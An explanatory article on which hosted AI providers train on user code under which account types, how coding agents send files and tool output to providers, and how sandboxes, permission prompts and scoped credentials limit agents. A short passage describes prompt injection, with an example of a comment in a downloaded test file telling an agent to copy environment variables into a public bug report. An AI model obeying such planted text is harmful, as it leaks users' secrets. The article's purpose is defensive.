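# Whether hosted AI providers train on user inputs, and how to limit what coding agents can reach

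## What is sent to a hosted model, and what a coding agent can touch

Most of the large language models that people use are hosted, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, which receive the user's text over the internet and send back the model's reply. Programmers often use these models through a coding agent, a program that runs the model in a loop with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and using the network. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor.

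People who use a coding agent with a hosted model have two concerns. The first is what the provider does with the code and documents it receives, and in particular whether it trains on them, meaning that it uses them to adjust a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). The second is what the agent can read, change or send out while it runs on their own machine. The two are connected because the agent normally sends the provider whatever it reads. For example, an agent asked to "fix the failing test" normally sends the provider any files it reads while looking for the cause.

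### One request, several trips

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To open a file, it needs surrounding software, which programmers call a harness. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the layer of tools, memory, permission boundaries and execution loops that turns a stateless model into a working agent. A stateless model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the text of each request, called the prompt, has to contain everything the model should take into account.

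The harness therefore adds a good deal to the prompt before the user's message. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what Codex includes, in order: standing instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do, any instructions from the user's configuration files, the current folder and the type of command shell, and finally the user's message. The folder path can reveal the user name, as it does in Bolin's example. Claude Code also adds the state of the project's version history (current branch, changed files, recent commits) and CLAUDE.md, a file where a team records its conventions.

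Then the loop starts. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces a nearly identical request, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model's first output is a tool call, a structured request to run `npm test`, the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs it on the laptop and sends back the output, which shows three failures. Next the model requests `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts`, and the harness sends their contents. On the third turn the model requests an edit and another test run, and all three tests pass. The fourth output is text with no tool call, which ends the loop.

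On each of those trips, Codex sends the whole conversation again, as Bolin explains, so the total amount of data sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. It does this partly for privacy, because OpenAI would otherwise have to store the conversation between requests, which conflicts with zero data retention (an arrangement under which a provider doesn't keep prompts and responses after it has answered).

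Anthropic's *Explore the context window* simulates a similar repair and counts it in tokens, the word fragments that models work with. The user's request takes 45 tokens and follows about 7,850 tokens of instructions, notes and project information. Four source files add 6,900 tokens, a search through the code adds 600 and the test output adds 1,200. By the time the model reports that the bug is gone, the conversation contains around 19,700 tokens, of which the user typed roughly one in 440. If every later step takes its own request, the agent sends `auth.ts` eight times. The figures are illustrative and real sessions vary a lot, but they show how little of the traffic the user writes or sees. For example, the terminal shows only the line "Read auth.ts" when 2,400 tokens of file contents go to the model.

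Command output is the least predictable part of what is sent. A failing test may print file paths, internal server names, a customer record copied into the test data, or a database address with the password in it. The next prompt includes all of this tool output.

If the agent runs on the laptop, files it never opens generally stay there. The web version of Claude Code instead clones the repository (the project's folder of code with its history) to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A subagent, a second model session with its own prompt, also sends the files it reads to the provider. In the simulation, a subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token summary. This saves room in the main conversation, but the provider still receives all 6,100 tokens.

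An agent can also get tools or data from outside the harness through an *MCP server*, a program that connects to the agent using a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. In the running example, an MCP server could fetch the bug report about the failing test from the company's issue tracker. OpenAI warns that when an agent calls a remote MCP server through OpenAI's programming interface (API), the data sent to that server falls under the server's own retention policy.

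### Five things a provider can do with the data

Of these, only processing is unavoidable. The model has to process the text of `auth.ts` to find the bug, so the provider's servers need it in readable form. Encryption in transit protects the text from eavesdroppers but not from the provider.

The provider may also log the request. A log can hold only metadata (time, account, number of tokens) or the content as well. OpenAI keeps logs to monitor for abuse, and these may contain prompts, responses and the results of automatic classifiers.

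In human review, a person reads some of what was sent, typically because a classifier flagged the conversation or the user submitted it as feedback. This is unlikely to happen to the developer with the failing test, but a promise not to train on inputs doesn't rule it out.

Retention is simply how long the provider stores any of this, for whatever purpose: minutes, 30 days, years, or until the user deletes it.

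Training on a file is harder to undo than storing it. A provider can delete a stored copy of `auth.ts` on request, but once training on the file has influenced a model's weights, there is no separate entry to delete.

"Not used for training" doesn't mean that the data isn't stored. As of December 2026, OpenAI's table of API services lists "No" under training for every service, which holds unless the customer opts in. But for most services the table also lists 30 days of abuse-monitoring logs, and stored conversations are kept until deleted. So a developer who sends `auth.ts` through the API may be right that OpenAI won't train on it, but a copy may still be on OpenAI's servers next week, where a reviewer could read it, a thief could steal it, or a court could order its release.

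It is easy to overlook how much feedback shares. Typing `/feedback` in Claude Code sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and the company keeps it for five years under the 2026 terms in its *Data usage*. If users agree to share a transcript after a satisfaction survey, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months and is not allowed to train on it.

Zero data retention is a provider's promise not to store customer data, but it has exceptions. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* allows storage to meet legal obligations and combat misuse. OpenAI keeps for manual review any image that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, even for customers with zero retention. The promise also doesn't cover the user's own laptop, where Claude Code writes each session to an unencrypted file and keeps it for 30 days by default. A password printed in test output is therefore stored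 in a second place on the disk.

### Whose rights the agent has

An operating system mostly decides access by user account, so a coding agent that Alice starts can usually open any file she can. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* traces the security problem to the agent running command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* presents this access as a feature: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

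For somebody who only wanted a test repaired, this opens up quite a lot:

- Other repositories, which usually sit in neighbouring folders. One of them may hold a client's code under a confidentiality agreement.
- SSH keys, small files (normally in `~/.ssh`) with which a computer proves its owner's identity to servers and code-hosting sites. Unless a passphrase protects the key, anyone with a copy can generally log in as the owner.
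- Environment variables, named values that a shell hands to the programs it starts. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in them.
- Cloud logins, such as the file `~/.aws/credentials` for Amazon's cloud. Depending on the account, these can be enough to delete a company's production database.
- The network. What the agent has read, it can also send, to any address that the laptop can reach.

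Limits on a coding agent's own file tools don't necessarily keep it from reading secrets. In GitLab's agent, those tools stay inside the project's repository and skip files that version control is set to ignore, which is where secrets tend to be. But GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* adds that the agent's shell commands can reach all files, and that the agent has access to every environment variable in the session except three named tokens.

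An agent can also use a key without reading it. When it runs `git push` to upload the repaired code, git finds the SSH key by itself, so the agent could still push if the key's contents were hidden from the model.

A coding agent can have the user's full rights, but products narrow them to different degrees. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex restricts the commands it runs by default, and the same restrictions apply to a test runner it starts. Cursor asks before sensitive actions, but not before reading files or searching code, according to its *Agent Security*.

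An agent fixing a test usually wouldn't go near the SSH keys, but it might if it searched too widely by mistake or followed somebody else's instructions. Security researchers worry most about the second case, called *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or tool result as if it were the user's instruction. In the running example, a comment in a downloaded test file could tell the agent to copy the environment variables into a public bug report. NVIDIA lists pull requests, version histories, instruction files and MCP responses among the places where an attacker can plant such text.

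This can work because the loop puts the user's request, the test output and the stranger's comment into one long prompt. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents (OpenClaw and three relatives), not coding agents, and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted material in this way. Codex attaches a role to each message to indicate how much weight it should have, but the role is also just input to the model, and nothing in the format forces the model to follow it.

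### Promises, instructions and refusals

The protections on offer against all this differ in what makes them hold, and it's easy to mistake one for another.

A contractual limit is a provider's promise, such as not to train on `auth.ts` or to delete its copy after 30 days. Breaking the promise can have legal consequences, but developers can't check from their own machine whether the provider complies, and they have little else to rely on once the file has been sent.

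A behavioural limit is something the model has learned or read. For example, a developer might write in CLAUDE.md that the agent must never open `.env`, where projects commonly keep secrets. This is often enough, but it can fail when the model misunderstands the rule or when injected text leads the model to disregard it. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* says, "Instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement". Pirch and colleagues likewise note that later text can override security guidance that works only through the model.

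A limit is enforced if software other than the model blocks an action regardless of what the model outputs. A rough test is whether the limit would still hold if the model were trying its best to get around it.

By that test, enforced limits vary in strength. The simplest is the *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. In manual mode, for example, Claude Code shows the command `npm test`, displays a notice that it requires approval, and waits. This protection weakens with repetition because people tend to click yes after many prompts, as both NVIDIA and Microsoft warn. The user can also choose not to be asked about `npm test` again, which puts the command on an *allowlist*, a list of permitted commands, paths or network destinations. Anything not on the list is refused or needs the user's approval.

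Anthropic stresses that the harness, not the model, checks these rules. But the harness checks the text of a command, which may not show much about what the command will do. `npm test` runs whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited those files. NVIDIA points out that once a command has started other programs, the harness can no longer see or control what they do. Anthropic says a rule that blocks a shell command is not a security boundary, because a differently written command can run the same program.

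A *sandbox* is an environment, enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine, that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Inside one, `npm test` might be able to write only to the project folder, and a connection from the test code to an unknown address would fail. The limit applies to the running process, so it holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests", according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. How much a sandbox protects depends on its settings, and Anthropic's still lets commands read `~/.ssh` by default.

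Auto mode is the usual starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code as of December 2026. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that in this mode a second model reviews actions in place of the user. The harness enforces its refusals, so the first model can't simply ignore them. But the second model can make mistakes about which actions to refuse.

The remote service can also enforce limits through a *scoped credential*, a key or token restricted to particular resources, actions and a period of time. If the failing test needs a private software package, the developer can give the agent a token that only reads that package and expires after an hour, instead of a login that opens the whole company account. If the token leaks, someone else could read the package during that hour, but the service will reject any other request made with it.

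None of these controls cuts off the agent's connection to the model. A sandbox around shell commands may not cover the agent's other tools. VS Code's sandbox covers commands and their child processes, but the agent's built-in tools for reading and editing go through separate permission checks. In Codex, tools from MCP servers must provide their own safeguards. Even if a sandbox covers every tool, the harness has to send `auth.ts` to the provider for the model to repair it. An enforced limit can keep the SSH key and the neighbouring repository out of the prompt, but for a file the agent is supposed to read, the developer has to rely on the provider's terms.

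## Which providers train on inputs, by type of account

Whether a provider may train on Alice's files usually depends more on the type of account than on the company. Suppose the failing test is in a private repository, and her agent sends the same files whichever account she uses. In 2026, the provider may typically train on them if she uses her own subscription or a free API key. By default, it doesn't train on them if she uses a seat her employer pays for, a paid API key, or her company's account on a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several makers.

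### The same session under five accounts

Personal plans carry the most risk. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals send through ChatGPT or Codex until they opt out. Anthropic applies a single rule to its Free, Pro and Max plans, and to Claude Code when the user signs in with one of those accounts. Paying for Pro or Max doesn't keep code out of training, because the policy depends on whether the account falls under the provider's consumer terms or its *commercial terms*, the contract for business seats, enterprise accounts and API use.

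Codex has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which presumably means the files and tools around a task as well as the conversation. Opting out in ChatGPT or through OpenAI's privacy portal doesn't change this setting, so Alice has to check the Codex settings too.

With business seats, by contrast, OpenAI doesn't train by default on data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise or Edu (OpenAI, 2026), and Anthropic doesn't train on Team or Enterprise data unless the customer has chosen to provide it.

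As with a business seat, providers generally don't train on inputs sent through a paid API key by default. OpenAI has had this default for its API since March 2023. Customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out the API. With Anthropic, an organisation's administrator can enrol the whole organisation in the Development Partner Program, which supplies material for training. An employee might have to ask the administrator whether the organisation is enrolled.

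A free Gemini API key is easy to misjudge because the code a developer writes for it looks the same as the code for a paid key. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since March 23, divide the service into paid and unpaid. Google uses prompts and responses from the unpaid service to develop its products and machine learning, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. Google first disconnects the text from the user's account, key and project, but this wouldn't remove a customer's name from test data in a prompt. The terms tell developers not to submit confidential material to the unpaid service.

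When a developer uses a paid API key, Google doesn't use the prompts or responses to improve its products. It logs both for a limited period to detect violations of its usage policy and to make any disclosures the law requires. A key counts as paid only if it belongs to a cloud project with an active billing account. With either a paid or an unpaid key, Google stores the prompts and output for 30 days if the developer lets the model look things up in Google Search.

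With the fifth type of account, Claude Code reaches the model through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic treats this as commercial use and doesn't train on the inputs, and Bedrock customers can't join the Development Partner Program. Claude Code also turns off usage metrics, error reports and `/feedback` by default. It still sends Anthropic satisfaction survey ratings and the name of any website its fetching tool is about to visit, unless someone disables these. Amazon's contract determines how long Amazon keeps the prompts.

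A cloud platform may still send customers' text to the model's maker. For example, requests to Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform go to Anthropic's infrastructure. A separate 30-day storage rule covers Anthropic's strongest models.

Google's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) for Gemini CLI*, from 2025, stated that whether Google trained on inputs to Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, depended on how the user signed in. Google trained on inputs from users with a personal Google account or an unpaid API key, but not from those with a paid key or a Google Cloud account. Two colleagues running the same command in the same repository could therefore be under opposite terms.

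That arrangement ended for individuals on June 18, 2026, when Gemini CLI stopped serving personal plans, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Google pointed those users to Antigravity, its newer family of coding products. Under the Antigravity terms, Google records what users do with the service, uses those records to improve its products and machine learning, and allows employees and contractors to read them. Users can change this in the settings and ask for deletion by email. Workspace and Google Cloud customers fall under the terms their administrator accepted.

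Antigravity's data collection setting has a misleading name, "Enable Telemetry". When it is on, Antigravity collects interactions to improve the product and its models, according to Google documentation quoted by a user in the forum thread *Antigravity data training opt out*. Another user, Allen2030, had asked for an opt-out in *Urgent* and complained of getting no answer. The reply on Google's forum was that turning telemetry off stops the collection. In Claude Code, telemetry means operational measurements such as response times, without any code or file paths, and turning it off does not opt the user out of training.

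### The other consumer products

According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), one setting in the Gemini app, Keep Activity, controls both training and saved chat history. When it is on, Google saves chats for 18 months by default, trains on them, and has human reviewers read a subset. When it is off, Google still keeps each chat for 72 hours to answer the user and protect its service, but doesn't train on it unless the user sends feedback.

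Google keeps chats that reviewers have seen for much longer, up to three years, and disconnects them from the user's account. Deleting the chat history therefore doesn't delete them. Somebody who pastes in a confidential file and then deletes the chat can't be sure that no reviewer's copy exists.

Turning off Keep Activity to opt out of training also stops Gemini from saving new chats and makes some connected apps unavailable. Engadget's 2026 overview, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, suggests that opting out shouldn't affect day-to-day use, which is too optimistic for Gemini.

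Microsoft's consumer Copilot, the general chatbot, trains on conversations by default. (GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant, is a separate product that switched to training by default in 2026.) In a 2025 version of its privacy FAQ, Microsoft promised not to train Copilot's models on uploaded files, whatever the user's privacy settings. By May 2026, it listed uploaded images and files among the data it trains on unless the user opts out.

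Microsoft removes names, phone numbers and similar details before training, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they also filter data. Filters for personal details don't help much with source code. For example, they would presumably not remove a company's unreleased pricing formula, because it contains no personal details.

xAI (2025) lets people who use its chatbot Grok turn off a setting called "Improve the model". They can also use Private Chat, which xAI doesn't train on and normally deletes within 30 days. Outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in may have no way to opt out. (Copilot works the other way: Microsoft doesn't train on the conversations of people who aren't signed in.) xAI doesn't train on content from its business customers.

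The FAQ with these terms dates from May 2025, which is old for this subject. Engadget's later overview adds that the social network X enrols every account in training by default, and that its setting covers both public posts and conversations with Grok. Grok's own app has a separate setting, so someone who uses both has to opt out in each.

Meta offers the least choice. According to Engadget, people in the United States can't opt out of training, and since December 2025 Meta has also used chats with Meta AI to target advertising.

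Under its February 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek could train its models on users' inputs and stored personal data in China, though its current practice may differ. The Chinese providers DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) have released the weights of many of their models, so other companies can host them. When someone uses Kimi through an American hosting company, that company's terms apply, and Moonshot's matter only if the host passes the data on.

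### Cursor, and a product without terms

Cursor passes developers' code to model providers, so both Cursor's and the providers' commitments matter. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* makes nearly all of these protections depend on a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is on, Cursor doesn't train on the code, and its agreements with model providers prohibit them from storing the code or training on it. However, a provider may store a conversation that triggers its abuse detectors, and some models aren't covered by the agreements and need an administrator's approval.

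When Privacy Mode is off, Cursor may store code, prompts and editing actions, and train its models on them. It may also share prompts with the maker of the model the user selects, except for accounts created before October 15, 2025.

Every Cursor request goes through Cursor's servers, which assemble the final prompt, so developers can't bypass Cursor by using their own API key. Using one can even weaken the protection, because zero data retention doesn't apply to requests made with the user's own key, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. The policy of the key's provider applies instead.

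For companies, the same help page says in one place that Privacy Mode is on by default for all team members, and in another that it is on by default for Enterprise teams. Either way, an administrator can enforce it for everyone.

When Cursor indexes a project to make it searchable, it uploads the code in small pieces and turns them into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a piece of text is about. It doesn't keep the readable code after the request ends, but it may keep the embeddings and file names.

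In August 2026, Cursor launched Origin, a service for hosting repositories, and turned it on by default for paid plans. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *Cursor Origin is on by default, and its data terms are missing*, that Cursor had published no data terms for it. Origin can also connect to an organisation's GitHub account and show repositories the user selects alongside its own. The missing terms matter more than they would for a chatbot because a hosting service holds whole repositories, while a coding agent on a laptop sends only what it reads. Customers had no published promise to hold Cursor to, although the lack of terms doesn't mean that Cursor trains on the code in Origin.

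The table gives the position for each type of account, with the date of the terms. (The EEA, or European Economic Area, is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.)

| Account | Trains by default? | How to opt out | Storage and human review | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT and Codex, personal | Yes | "Improve the model for everyone" in Data Controls, or the privacy portal; separate switch for Codex environments | Chats stay in the history; Temporary Chats 30 days | 2026 |
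| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu | No | Not needed | Enterprise and Edu customers set the period | January 2026 |
| OpenAI: API | No | Not needed | Abuse logs for 30 days for most services | November 2026 |
| Anthropic: Free, Pro, Max, including Claude Code | Yes, though new users can choose at sign-up | Privacy settings | 5 years if training is on, 30 days if off | May 2026 |
| Anthropic: Team, Enterprise, API | No | Not needed | 30 days as standard | May 2026 |
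| Anthropic: Claude Code through Bedrock | Not by Anthropic | Not needed | Amazon's contract applies | May 2026 |
| Google: Gemini app, personal | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months, or 72 hours if off; reviewed chats up to 3 years | May 2026 |
| Google: Antigravity, personal | Yes | Turn off "Enable Telemetry" | Staff and contractors may read; deletion on request | 2026 |
| Google: Gemini API, unpaid | Yes, except in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Use a project with billing | Human reviewers may read | March 2026 |
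| Google: Gemini API, paid | No | Not needed | Logs for a limited period, to detect misuse | March 2026 |
| Microsoft: Copilot, personal | Yes | Privacy settings | 18 months; some human review, with no opt-out | May 2026 |
| xAI: Grok, personal | Yes | "Improve the model" in the settings | Until the user deletes; some staff may read | May 2025 |
| Meta AI, according to Engadget | Yes | None in the US; objection form in the EU and UK | Also feeds advertising | 2026 |
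| Cursor: editor | If Privacy Mode is off | Turn on Privacy Mode | Zero retention with exceptions if on; may store code if off | June 2026 |
| Cursor Origin, according to Constantin | No published terms | No published terms | No published terms | August 2026 |

### Anthropic's change of August 2025

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic announced new consumer terms that let it train on chats and Claude Code sessions from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user allows it (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). Until then, Anthropic had distinguished itself from its competitors by not training on consumer chats, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*. The new terms did not change how Anthropic treats business seats or API use, including through Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

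The change applied only to new or resumed sessions. If a developer reopened a conversation from July to ask a follow-up question, the new terms covered that conversation.

If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep their data, including code files such as `auth.ts`, for up to five years. Otherwise, the existing 30-day period still applies. Anthropic says the longer period supports model development and safety work. Its *How long do you store my data?* states that the copies in its training systems are de-identified.

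Anthropic also changed how it handles feedback that users send from Claude Code. Before the new terms, it promised not to train generative models on that feedback, and it stored the transcripts for only 30 days because they might be sensitive. It now keeps them for five years.

Existing users saw the question in a pop-up window. They first had until September 28 to answer, but Anthropic moved the deadline to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, they had to answer to keep using Claude.

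Anthropic presented these changes as giving users a choice, which would help make future models safer and better at coding. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) instead interprets them as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler works for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes in the terms of online services. On this reading, Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, and now did so unless they turned it off.

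Both descriptions fit the facts. Anthropic did ask existing users, and Wheeler mentions that it also sent an email with the main changes, so Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* seems a little unfair in calling the change "quiet". But Wheeler's version captures what changed for people who leave the setting alone, whose chats stayed out of training under the old policy and can be used for it under the new one. Many people click through pop-ups to get back to work, so the default probably matters more to them than the wording of the question.

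### What an opt-out leaves open

Feedback is the exception a careful user is most likely to trigger. If Alice has opted out but clicks thumbs up on a ChatGPT answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule for Claude. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's identity and may train on it. Google collects the last 24 hours of chats along with the feedback, including uploads and data from connected apps, and keeps reviewed data for up to three years. In a long session, rating one answer can therefore share a lot of unrelated code with the provider.

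Conversations that a safety system flags are another exception. Anthropic may use them to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces the company's usage policy, even if the user has opted out. This is a narrower use than training the next Claude on the text. Anthropic keeps the flagged text for up to two years and the safety classifier's scores for up to seven. A developer testing their own login code for weaknesses could conceivably trigger a flag.

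Opting out of training doesn't stop human review. Microsoft offers no way to decline it, and reviews some conversations to improve its products as well as to check suspected violations. Outside research organisations may also examine Copilot conversations to help Microsoft detect harm. At Google, reviewers may still see chats for safety purposes when Keep Activity is off, and the company still turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

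None of the companies offers to undo past training, and Anthropic says that data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. Anthropic promises not to use old chats in future training once the user turns off the training setting or deletes them. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI promise only to exclude new conversations. Engadget's general warning that old chats remain usable after an opt-out is therefore correct for those three companies but not for Claude.

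Even when training is on, Anthropic excludes raw content from MCP servers and connectors, which link a chatbot to services such as Google Drive, unless somebody copies it directly into the conversation. If an MCP server fetches a bug report for Alice, the report stays out of training, but a paragraph she pastes from it into her next message may be included. It's less clear what happens when Claude quotes that paragraph in its reply. The exclusion also doesn't seem to cover `auth.ts`, since Claude Code opens local files with its own tools and not through a connector.

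Google has no such exclusion for the Gemini app. It saves information from connected apps and may use it to improve Gemini. The connected services handle their own copies under their own policies.

For a single sensitive question, a private chat is the simplest option. Anthropic doesn't train on Incognito chats even if the user has allowed training in general, and temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini have the same effect. These modes are features of the chat apps, so developers using a coding agent will mostly have to rely on their account settings.

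### How the law shapes the defaults

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data, and British law is similar. One ground is consent, which requires a clear act by the user, so a company relying on it has to ask users to opt in. Another is the company's "legitimate interests", weighed against the interests of the person whose data it is. A company relying on this ground doesn't have to ask first, but people can object.

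In Google's notice for the Gemini app, the default follows from the legal basis for using the data. Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with written chats, and Keep Activity is on by default. It relies on consent for audio and Live recordings, which it doesn't use to improve its services unless the user allows it.

xAI (2025) also bases training on legitimate interests in its privacy addendum for Europe, and directs Europeans who object to the settings. In practice, then, the European right to object can amount to the same switch that Americans have. The right covers only personal data, while the switch covers everything in the conversation, so for a repository full of code the switch is actually the broader protection.

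The law makes a bigger difference where a company doesn't let other users opt out. People in the EU and the UK can send Meta a form objecting to training, but Americans can't. Google goes further with its API and applies the paid service's data terms to free use in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, which keeps those users' inputs out of training. Free users in the US don't get this protection.

Such regional exemptions can lapse. Microsoft announced in *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) that it would not train on consumer data from the EEA "until further notice". Its May 2026 list of exempt countries named Brazil, China (apart from Hong Kong), Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam, but not the EEA. Copilot users in the EEA may want to check their settings.

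## GitHub Copilot's 2026 switch to training by default

Microsoft owns GitHub, a code-hosting site. At the end of 2025, Microsoft's *Manage GitHub Copilot policies, features, and extensions for individuals* stated that, by default, neither GitHub nor its affiliates nor any third party would train on prompts, suggestions or code snippets from people who used GitHub Copilot on a personal plan. The settings page displayed this rule, but users couldn't change it, even to contribute their code.

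On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opted out. The company plans, Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise, stayed out of training, as did student and teacher accounts, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. People who had already opted out of data collection for product improvements didn't have to opt out again, because GitHub applied their earlier choice to training.

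### What GitHub collects, and what "at rest" means

The policy covers what GitHub calls interaction data, meaning what passes through Copilot while somebody uses it:

- prompts, and the code that the model sees with them
- suggestions that the user accepts or edits
- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation that the user writes
- file names, the structure of the repository, and how the user moves around in it
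- use of Copilot's features, such as chat and inline suggestions
- thumbs up or down on a suggestion

Even a file name can give away an unannounced product or the name of a customer.

GitHub also lists what it excludes from training, including the content of issues, discussions and "private repositories at rest". Code at rest is the copy stored on GitHub's servers. But when Copilot processes part of a private repository to answer a request, that part becomes interaction data, and GitHub may train on it. GitHub says it chose the phrase "at rest" for this reason.

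Suppose Alice's private repository has 400 files, and Copilot processes `auth.ts` and `auth.test.ts` to repair her failing test. GitHub may train on what Copilot processed from those two files, but not on the other 398. As she keeps using Copilot, more of her files become available for training. After a few months of daily work, Copilot may well have processed most of a small repository.

Under the terms described in GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users keep ownership of their code but, unless they opt out, give GitHub and its affiliates a licence to train on their inputs and outputs. For private repositories, a new clause limits this to content that the user provides as input to an AI feature. GitHub adds that these terms may cover more products in future.

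The affiliates include Microsoft, which may use the data to develop its own AI unless the user has opted out. GitHub promises not to give the data to outside model providers "for their own independent training", but outside companies may still handle the code. GitHub's FAQ, which ITPro quotes, allows service providers to help with training on GitHub's behalf. Users with paid plans can also let Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents work in their repositories.

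### A contractor on a personal plan

The policy can let GitHub train on code that the Copilot user doesn't own. Suppose Alice repairs the test as a freelance contractor. Her client, a two-person startup, keeps its code in a private repository under the founder's personal GitHub account. Alice pays for Copilot Pro herself and has never opened the training setting. When she asks Copilot for help, GitHub may train on her prompt, the client's code that Copilot processes, and the fix she accepts.

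The founder may have opted out months ago, but that covers only the founder's own use of Copilot. GitHub attaches the choice to the person using the assistant. So the same repair can have different results:

| Who owns the repository | Alice's Copilot plan | Her training setting | May GitHub train on the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder, on a personal account | Her own Pro plan | On | Yes, even if the founder has opted out |
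| The founder, on a personal account | Her own Pro plan | Off | No |
| The client's company | A Business seat from the client | Not shown | No |
| A company with an enterprise account | Her own Pro plan | On | No, because GitHub excludes enterprise-owned repositories |

A contractor shouldn't rely too heavily on the last row. The announcement doesn't define "enterprise-owned" or explain how GitHub recognises such a repository when Copilot is working on a local copy. It also doesn't make clear whether the exclusion covers the many companies that keep their code under an ordinary organisation account.

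If Alice opts out in June, GitHub stops collecting her sessions for training, but it doesn't promise to remove the ones it collected in April and May.

The client can't see Alice's setting, so about all it can do is put a rule in the contract. Washington State University has a rule for its own code. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot only through licences that the university manages. Anyone who wants to use a personal plan on university code has to turn training off and get written approval first. Requiring approval is sensible because a user who has turned training off can turn it on again.

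### The arguments for and against

GitHub argues mainly that data from real use makes Copilot better. It built its first models from public data and hand-written code samples. Over the past year it added interaction data from Microsoft employees, and developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub expects data from a more varied group of users to improve the models for a wider range of work, and said it would also start using its own employees' data.

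This is some evidence that interaction data helps, but GitHub gave no figures. Acceptance rate measures how often developers keep a suggestion, which is not quite the same as whether the code is correct or secure. The experiment also has little bearing on consent. Microsoft's employees were presumably working mostly on Microsoft's own code, so the company could decide for itself whether to allow training on it, but Alice's client has made no such decision.

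GitHub also argues that the change follows "established industry practices". That is accurate for personal plans, and Anthropic had made its own switch the year before. But before the change, Copilot had a stricter rule than the rest of the industry, and some users may have chosen Copilot for that reason.

The more familiar objection is that training is on by default. The setting, which nobody could turn on before, was switched on even for users who missed the announcement. GitHub softened this by giving 30 days' notice, keeping earlier refusals in force, and letting individual developers who opt out keep all of Copilot's features.

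The objection about other people's code is harder to answer, because notifying Alice doesn't give her client a choice. She licenses inputs to GitHub that may not be hers to license, and she may break a confidentiality agreement without noticing. Personal data raises the same problem. GitHub relies on legitimate interests for AI development in the EEA and the UK, but a customer whose record somebody copied into the test data is unlikely to know there is anything to object to.

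A repository-level setting would solve much of this problem, because the owner could opt out of training for everyone who works on the code. GitHub already gives enterprise customers something similar by excluding the repositories they own, and a two-person startup would find such a setting at least as useful.

### Changes since April

By June 2026, GitHub had added Copilot Max to the plans whose data it uses for training. Its documentation also describes the data as interactions with "GitHub features and services", which is broader than the Copilot interactions in the March announcement, though this may just be loose wording. To opt out, users open their Copilot settings and set "Allow GitHub to use my data for AI model training" to Disabled. The setting doesn't appear for accounts with a Business or Enterprise licence, so a contractor who can't find it may have a licence through a client.

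In August, GitHub (2026) announced that it planned to merge Copilot Chat on its website and in its mobile app with its cloud agent, which works on tasks on GitHub's servers. From the relaunch, no earlier than September 28, GitHub would keep chats for the life of the account instead of 28 days. People who declined the merged version would lose Copilot on the website and in the app. The announcement makes no exception for people who have opted out of training.

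GitHub seems to have kept the training default. In November, Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* still listed Free, Pro, Pro+ and Max as plans on which GitHub may train unless the user opts out. The reviewers also ran Copilot's chat and agents in the VS Code editor without signing in to GitHub, using a model they had added themselves. This avoids the training policy, which applies to people who sign in, but the reviewers found the setup unstable.

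### OpenAI's plan to train despite an opt-out

GitHub honoured the choices of users who had already opted out of training. In late October 2026, by contrast, OpenAI announced a plan that would have overridden opt-outs by security researchers in its Daybreak Blue programme.

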